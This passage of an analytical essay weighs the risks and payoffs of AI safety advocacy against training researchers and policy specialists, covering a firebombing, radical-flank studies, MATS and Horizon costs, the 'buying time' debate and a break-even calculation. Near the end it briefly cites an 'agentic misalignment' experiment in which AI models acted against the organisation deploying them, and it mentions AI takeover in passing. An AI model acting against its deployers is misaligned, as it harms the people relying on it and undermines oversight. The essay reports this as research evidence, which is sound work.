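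The reputational damage falls partly on people who did nothing wrong. Holly Elmore was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with Congress when reporters began asking her about the firebombing. In September, *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported a project to monitor activism, which might discourage peaceful members from taking part. Past remarks can also do harm. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman to lead its public engagement in 2025, and parted with him after it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risks.

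### Can radicals help moderates?

A movement's more extreme part, or radical flank, can make the rest of the movement look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, published in 2022. Participants read about moderate and radical groups in the animal rights or climate movement. When the radicals used extreme tactics such as property destruction or violence, participants saw the moderates as less radical and supported them more. Extreme demands did not have this effect if the radicals' tactics were moderate.

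The same three researchers found in 2018 that violence can also help the other side. When people read that anti-racist protesters had attacked white nationalists, they supported the protesters less and the white nationalists more.

The two results are compatible, because the moderates in the later experiments were a clearly separate group. The public may not distinguish between AI campaigners so clearly. Pause AI and Stop AI have similar names, their founders once worked together, and journalists wrote about both after an attack by somebody who allegedly belonged to neither. The experiments also measured immediate reactions to short descriptions, not the effect of months of news about a real firebombing.

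Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) measured how Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s affected votes. Counties near nonviolent protests moved 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points towards the Democrats in presidential elections. Nonviolent protests were particularly effective at winning favourable attention when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. Violence by protesters shifted news coverage from civil rights to crime and disorder. To isolate the effect of this violence, Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, when riots followed the assassination of Martin Luther King. He estimated that the riots moved white voters 1.5 to 7.9 points towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election.

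The range is wide, and riots in more than 100 cities are very different from a lone attack on an executive. Even so, the study is better evidence of what voters do than the experiments are, and it suggests that a movement has little to gain from violence, even leaving aside the moral objection. Peaceful lawbreaking is harder to judge. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026. The occupation was closer to a civil rights sit-in than to a riot, but civil rights protesters gained sympathy largely because others attacked them, and the students could not count on that.

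### Rules that outlast their purpose

A campaign can also succeed in passing a harmful law. Ngo's *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025) uses environmentalism as a warning. He blames the movement for blocking nuclear power, golden rice (a crop modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency) and geoengineering research, and for environmental reviews that hold up clean energy. Ngo told his audience to take these claims at about 80% of their stated strength, and he credited the movement with directing money to solar power.

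Ngo imagined AI safety making similar mistakes. A ban on open-source models might slow research into how models work. Badly written rules might stop companies from using new safety techniques. Concentrating control of AI in a few places might even make it easier for an AI system to take over. He also thinks governments add rules far more readily than they remove them, so mistakes accumulate.

Ngo gives examples but does not measure how often safety rules do more harm than good. The history of other technologies gives his worry some support. American regulators kept their ban on human trials of strep A vaccines for decades, and Germany's nuclear phase-out probably increased deaths from air pollution. But governments sometimes remove rules quickly. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and President Trump revoked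 it less than 15 months later.

That threshold shows how a rule can also become outdated while still in force. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computing power to reach the same ability. After three years they need 1/27 as much, and a model that would once have exceeded the limit falls far below it. Meanwhile, computing power gets cheaper, and ordinary commercial models may exceed the limit without being unusually dangerous. The rule then burdens the developers of those models and misses some of the developers it was meant for.

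Legislators could require a regulator to update the threshold, or give the law an expiry date. But a law with an expiry date can lapse while its supporters still want it, as the US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons did in 2004, when its ten-year term ended and Congress did not renew it. A pause that expired automatically would end even if nobody had learned to control superintelligence. It might be better to require a review every two years and continue the pause unless independent evaluators found that developers had met published safety conditions. Companies would then have a reason to meet the conditions, and campaigners would have to accept that the pause could end.

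### Which risks have the strongest evidence

The ranking below is a judgement about how well the evidence supports each danger, and not about how much harm it would do.

| Rank | Risk | Evidence | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Violence | Real attacks and threats; studies of other movements show lost support, but the role of warnings is uncertain | Trust may recover, but nobody can reverse a death |
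| 2 | Harmful rules | Good examples from other technologies, but no binding slowdown of AI to study | Legislators can repeal the rules, but not undo harm already done |
| 3 | Polarisation | A clear party gap in 2026, with no proof that campaigners caused it | Slowly, if climate change is a guide |
| 4 | Acceleration by new companies | Well-documented links, but an unknown effect on timing | No, because rivals would keep the knowledge |
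| 5 | Suspicion of power-seeking | Examples of backlash, but no good comparison with other movements | Mostly, through open membership and named donors |
| 6 | A race by a half-alarmed government | A plausible argument, one main precedent and mixed evidence from 2026 | Hardly, once a rival has started racing too |

Campaigners should worry more about acceleration and a government race than the rankings of these risks suggest, because a mistake there could have permanent effects. Suspicion is the easiest risk to reduce. PauseAI includes violence and a race with China in its list of possible failures but calls everything on the list reversible, which is too optimistic for these two.

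## Comparison with training researchers and policy specialists

A donor who finds these risks too high can fund other kinds of field-building (increasing the number, skill and resources of people working on a problem). They could pay to train researchers to make AI safer, place specialists in government, or help persuade AI researchers one at a time that their work may be dangerous, none of which requires voters to care about AI.

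### Training safety researchers

The MATS fellowship pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. It has trained 446 fellows in four years, and they have co-written more than 150 papers. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni now work directly on AI safety or security, and about 10% have co-founded organisations.

In summer 2026 each MATS fellow received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing power, as well as housing, meals and travel. For a cohort of 120, the stipends and computing alone come to about $3.2 million. MATS has since moved to three cohorts a year and added a track for people who want to found organisations.

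It is hard to say how many alumni joined AI companies. When MATS surveyed its early cohorts in 2024, 78% of the 72 people who replied were doing alignment research and only one was working on making AI more capable. Two more alumni of those cohorts, who replied late or were not in that count, also reported doing so. Two of the three were at Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities. Other alumni joined companies to work on safety.

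A 2025 survey by MATS is of limited help. Its cohort figures work out to 81% of 106 alumni in a "frontier lab" category and 95% in an "AI safety org" category, so at least three-quarters were in both. MATS also acknowledges that successful alumni were more likely to reply.

Some fellows would have become researchers anyway. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026, and anyone selected probably had other options. MATS could measure its effect by choosing at random among borderline applicants and comparing the careers of those it accepted and rejected a few years later.

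### Placing policy specialists

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people who understand AI or biotechnology and places them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Placements last up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Horizon's job notice *Senior Program Associate* reports more than 80 placements since 2022 and another 35 fellows in 2026. Every fellow has found a placement.

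Grantable, a directory of grants, lists a fellow's pay as $113,000 a year, plus $15,000 for health care and up to $6,000 for training and moving costs. At that rate, $1 million pays for about seven fellows for a year, not counting Horizon's own staff costs. More than 90% of alumni go on to full-time jobs in policy and government, which could include jobs on AI companies' policy teams.

Horizon also runs a cheaper, part-time programme that people can join remotely. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)* describes 45 participants in the programme's second cohort and a plan for 100 to 150 a year, with career grants of up to $100,000 each.

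Whether fellows stay in government is a reasonable measure of a career programme's success but a poor measure of whether it slows AI development, because a fellow may work on biotechnology or conclude that America should build advanced AI faster. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written for donors, Founders Pledge said it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence, although all the fellows interviewed felt Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service.

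### Persuading AI researchers one by one

In 2022, before founding Humans in Control, Vael Gates and colleagues interviewed 97 AI researchers and discussed why advanced AI might be dangerous. Five or six months later, about half of those who replied to a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it. A conversation costs far less than a fellowship, so 15% would be impressive if the new actions were substantial. But the actions could have been small, and there was no comparison group.

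ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps in machine learning and AI safety, falls between persuasion and training. Its founder, who now runs CeSIA, says that about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni now work in places such as the EU's AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and MATS. The founder thinks the field needs advocates more than it needs researchers.

The table compares these three approaches with building influence. The entries are judgements.

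| | Building influence for slowing | Training researchers | Placing policy specialists | Persuading AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it produces | Organised voters and public pressure | Safety methods and evidence of danger | Informed staff who can draft and advise | Insiders who change jobs or speak out |
| How soon | Usually years, faster after a shock | Months for a paper, years for a dependable method | Advice within months, laws within years | Weeks to months |
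| How people measure it | Active members, meetings, votes | Papers, citations, jobs | Placements, careers in government | Follow-up surveys, job changes |
| How it fails | Backlash, or members without influence | Research that nobody uses, or that makes AI more capable | Superiors ignore the advice | The researcher becomes keener to build AI |
| Can people undo it? | Hardly, if the issue becomes partisan | Not once a method is public | Mostly, though bad laws can last | Not easily |
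| Does it need AI companies' goodwill? | Little | Partly, for mentors, jobs and access to models | Little | A great deal |

### The case for buying time

In November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez urged many safety researchers to stop doing technical research and work on delaying dangerous AI. They estimated that about 20% were "buying time" and thought that 40–60% should be. Their main reason was that a delay benefits everyone in the field. The best researchers might be 50 to 100 times as valuable as a typical one, so a typical researcher could do more good by giving the best ones another month than by working alongside them.

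They placed the most value on time just before dangerous systems arrive, because researchers would know more by then and AI assistants might make a year of research five to ten times as valuable as one in 2022. They roughly estimated that an hour spent buying time would gain 1.5 to 5 hours of quality-adjusted research.

They mostly wanted to change minds at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic through meetings, tests for dangerous behaviour, and experiments that made theoretical worries concrete, rather than through marches. Their follow-up, *Ways to buy time*, likewise began with better resources for explaining the danger. They admitted they had little experience of government. Their reasons for valuing delay apply equally to a group like PauseAI, but their optimism about achieving delay doesn't extend to such a group.

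Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the world would get worse if many people followed this advice. He expected a community organised around political action to reason less honestly, because exaggeration helps people win power. He also thought that telling people how powerful AI would be mostly made them want to help build it. He considered buying time one of the best uses of his own career, but objected to sending thousands of less experienced people to do it.

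Later events partly support both sides. A testing project that Larsen and colleagues recommended became METR, an organisation that evaluates leading companies' models. In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI company employees asked for ways to pace development, the kind of internal concern the 2022 plan was meant to create. But the plan also included the possibility that tests might delay AI by several years, and the companies have kept releasing stronger models. The history of OpenAI and Anthropic also fits Habryka's worry about attracting AI builders.

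### Research or advocacy?

Thomas Larsen later founded the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied Congress to license the most advanced AI. In *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), CAIP's later director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued more broadly for moving money and staff from research to advocacy. He estimated that US AI governance had 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

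Green-Lowe reasoned that the value of the field's ideas is roughly their quality multiplied by the strength of the advocacy behind them, so improving a proposal achieves nothing if nobody promotes it. He also thought the basic problem was already clear: a company keeps the profits from releasing AI early but bears only part of the harm. Further study would not change that incentive, and waiting would not make laws easier to write, since AI was changing faster each year.

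He argued that even a weak law would be worth its cost. CAIP estimated that compliance would cost the industry about $1 billion a year. If a law had a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, and each life was worth $1 million, its expected benefit would be $1 trillion. Opponents can reject the 0.1% figure or answer that a bad law might raise the risk by as much.

Funders who are cautious about advocacy usually reason that failed research mostly wastes money, whereas failed advocacy can make an issue partisan or leave a bad rule in place. The commentator Dean Ball takes superintelligence fairly seriously, but he prefers light rules because he thinks AI takeover is unlikely and doesn't trust the US government to regulate well. Comparing the number of people in advocacy and research can't settle whether this caution is justified, because a few good lobbyists might be able to use the work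 of many researchers.

In his first post, Green-Lowe appealed for money and warned that CAIP would close within 30 days without it. CAIP closed in 2025. In two years, its staff had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, and three offices had accepted its edits to draft bills. A former employee blamed funders for holding advocacy to too high a standard, but also blamed CAIP for hiring too quickly and lacking a clear direction. People familiar with the funding thought CAIP's own mistakes mattered most, so its closure is weak evidence about advocacy in general.

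The head of CeSIA took up the argument in July 2026 in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, which proposes one advocate, or even three, for every researcher. By Green-Lowe's figures, reaching equal numbers would mean moving about 73 people, fewer than MATS trains in one cohort. The essay's best evidence is that companies neglect precautions they already know about. The nonprofit SaferAI gave its highest score for managing risk, only 35%, to Anthropic. A company that copied the best practice of every rival would score 59%.

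The gap between 35% and 59% is a good argument for enforcement, and the remaining gap to 100% is an argument for more research, or for a slowdown while researchers do it. One reader doubted that existing practices were enough, and the head of CeSIA agreed that nobody knows how to control superintelligence reliably.

The CeSIA essay also reports that only one of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI used the word "takeover". A reader who searched for the idea instead of the word found 108 submissions, or 7%, that mentioned loss of control or a similar concern. Awareness was therefore low, but not quite as low as the first figure suggested. If, as the essay claims, officials need to hear a message many times from different people, the field needs more advocates, but each change of mind will also cost more.

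Opinion within AI safety has moved towards advocacy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute switched its main effort from research to communication, and AI safety leaders surveyed at a summit in February 2026 ranked advocacy, policy and governance as top priorities. By mid-2026, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, though advances in AI could explain much of that increase.

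### Donors who disagree about PauseAI

One donor who reviewed 28 organisations in 2024 put PauseAI US and CAIP among the top five and would not fund Horizon at all. One reader tended to rank the groups the other way, largely because they deferred to other people's judgement. When relying on their own, they disagreed less with the donor.

Another critic, who ran a nonprofit that was also looking for funders, thought PauseAI, and especially PauseAI US, would probably do more harm than good. In February 2024 PauseAI US held a protest against OpenAI "working with the Pentagon". According to the critic, OpenAI was only working on cybersecurity tools with a defence research agency and discussing suicide prevention for veterans, and some protesters felt misled when they found out. The critic also objected to an exaggerated claim about AI hacking on PauseAI's website, which its leaders corrected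 after a conversation. The critic feared that an expert who notices one false claim will dismiss everything else the group says.

The donor was less concerned about the Pentagon protest than the critic was. The donor wrote that PauseAI US might be less competent than an ideal protest group, but it was better than most protest groups that could exist. Another supporter argued that if doing nothing probably leads to disaster, a campaign would have to be very bad to make things worse.

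How much a campaign could make things worse depends on how likely disaster already is. Someone who puts the risk at 90% thinks a campaign can raise it by at most ten percentage points but could lower it by up to 90, while someone who puts it at 10% has much more to lose from a mistake. Neither estimate justifies misleading people, and a group can correct its facts without giving up its demand.

PauseAI has since changed its leadership and introduced a code of conduct, while PauseAI US remains separate. These changes address some of the criticism, but it is still unclear whether the campaign lost allies through earlier mistakes, because an official who quietly stops listening leaves no record.

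### A break-even example

This example works out how long $1 million of organising would have to delay AI development to do as much good as $1 million spent training researchers and policy specialists. All the numbers are invented.

Suppose training a researcher costs $100,000 in total, so $1 million trains ten. Five of them would not otherwise have become safety researchers, and each of those five works for four years before dangerous systems arrive. The money has bought 5 × 4 = 20 extra years of research.

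Suppose also that the field has 1,000 researchers. Delaying dangerous AI by a year would give them 1,000 extra years of research in total. To match the training, organising needs an expected delay of 20 ÷ 1,000 = 0.02 years, or about a week.

| Length of delay | Probability needed from $1 million |
|---|---|
| One month | 24% |
| Six months | 4% |
| One year | 2% |
| Five years | 0.4% |

An expected delay of one week per $1 million is a demanding target, equivalent to a 2% chance of a one-year delay. If every $1 million had an independent 2% chance of success, $50 million would have a 64% chance of delaying AI by a year. Safety groups and donors spent $48 million on the 2026 US elections and have not yet won a binding slowdown. The comparison is rough because most of that money supported safeguards rather than delay, but it gives campaigners a reason to hesitate before claiming 2%.

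The answer changes with the assumptions:

- If new researchers are half as productive as the average, organising needs only a 1% chance of a one-year delay.
- If the extra year comes just before dangerous systems arrive and is worth two ordinary years, the requirement also halves to 1%.
- If a fifth of delays do as much harm as the others do good, perhaps by helping reckless developers, the requirement rises to 3.3%.
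- If the field has only 200 researchers, it rises to 10%.

Training can backfire too. Suppose one of the ten trainees spends four years making AI more capable, in a field of 10,000 people doing the same. An average contributor would bring dangerous AI forward by about three and a half hours, so the 1,000 safety researchers would lose 0.4 years of work between them. That loss is small compared with the gain of 20 years, but one exceptional trainee who starts a successful AI company could cause a loss many times larger than the gain.

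The example counts only research time, so it leaves out anything governments might do with a delay, such as negotiating a treaty. It also treats all research as useful. A donor who thinks safety research is not making progress should place almost no value on training researchers, and should value delay only for its other uses.

### Where the approaches help each other and where they compete

The last item in the list shows one reason to fund both approaches. With five times as many researchers, each week of delay is worth five times as much. A slowdown also achieves little if nobody uses it to make AI safer.

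Research gives campaigners evidence as well. In every presentation to policymakers, the head of CeSIA uses an experiment on "agentic misalignment", in which AI models acted against the interests of the organisation deploying them. Policy specialists can turn such evidence into a bill or a way of checking compliance with a treaty. PauseAI leaves most of that work to others, in keeping with Moyer's division of roles.

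Specialists need politicians who want their advice. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* notes that Britain hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023, but the next-but-one summit in the series, held in Paris in early 2025, was called the "AI Action Summit". There the US vice president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. An adviser hired after the British summit might have had less chance to use their expertise by the time of the Paris one, even if they had learned more. Transformer's first recommendation is therefore to increase political interest in AI safety, which organisers are also trying to do.

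The approaches compete most directly for money, because many groups ask the same few donors. Grassroots groups can reduce this competition by finding donors who would not have funded research, such as union members or parents. A campaign that persuades a research funder to switch is worthwhile only if it achieves more than the research would have.

Competition for people is probably less of a problem at junior level. MATS turns away about 2,000 applicants per cohort, and *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026) describes months of mostly unsuccessful applications for AI safety research jobs. Some of these people might make good organisers or lobbyists, and research would lose little if they moved. Experienced people are harder to spare. Most advocates working on AI safety in Washington have at least ten years of experience, and few programmes train beginners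 for the work.

Reputation is harder to share, because some policy experts fear that officials will stop inviting them if they look like activists, and researchers may need AI companies for jobs or access to models. About ten civil society organisations recently sent an international consultation a joint submission that named no specific risk from AI, because they worried that officials would stop reading if it did. CeSIA refused to sign and sent its own. The softer submission may have preserved more access to officials, but a legislator who read only that one would not have learned what its signatories feared most.
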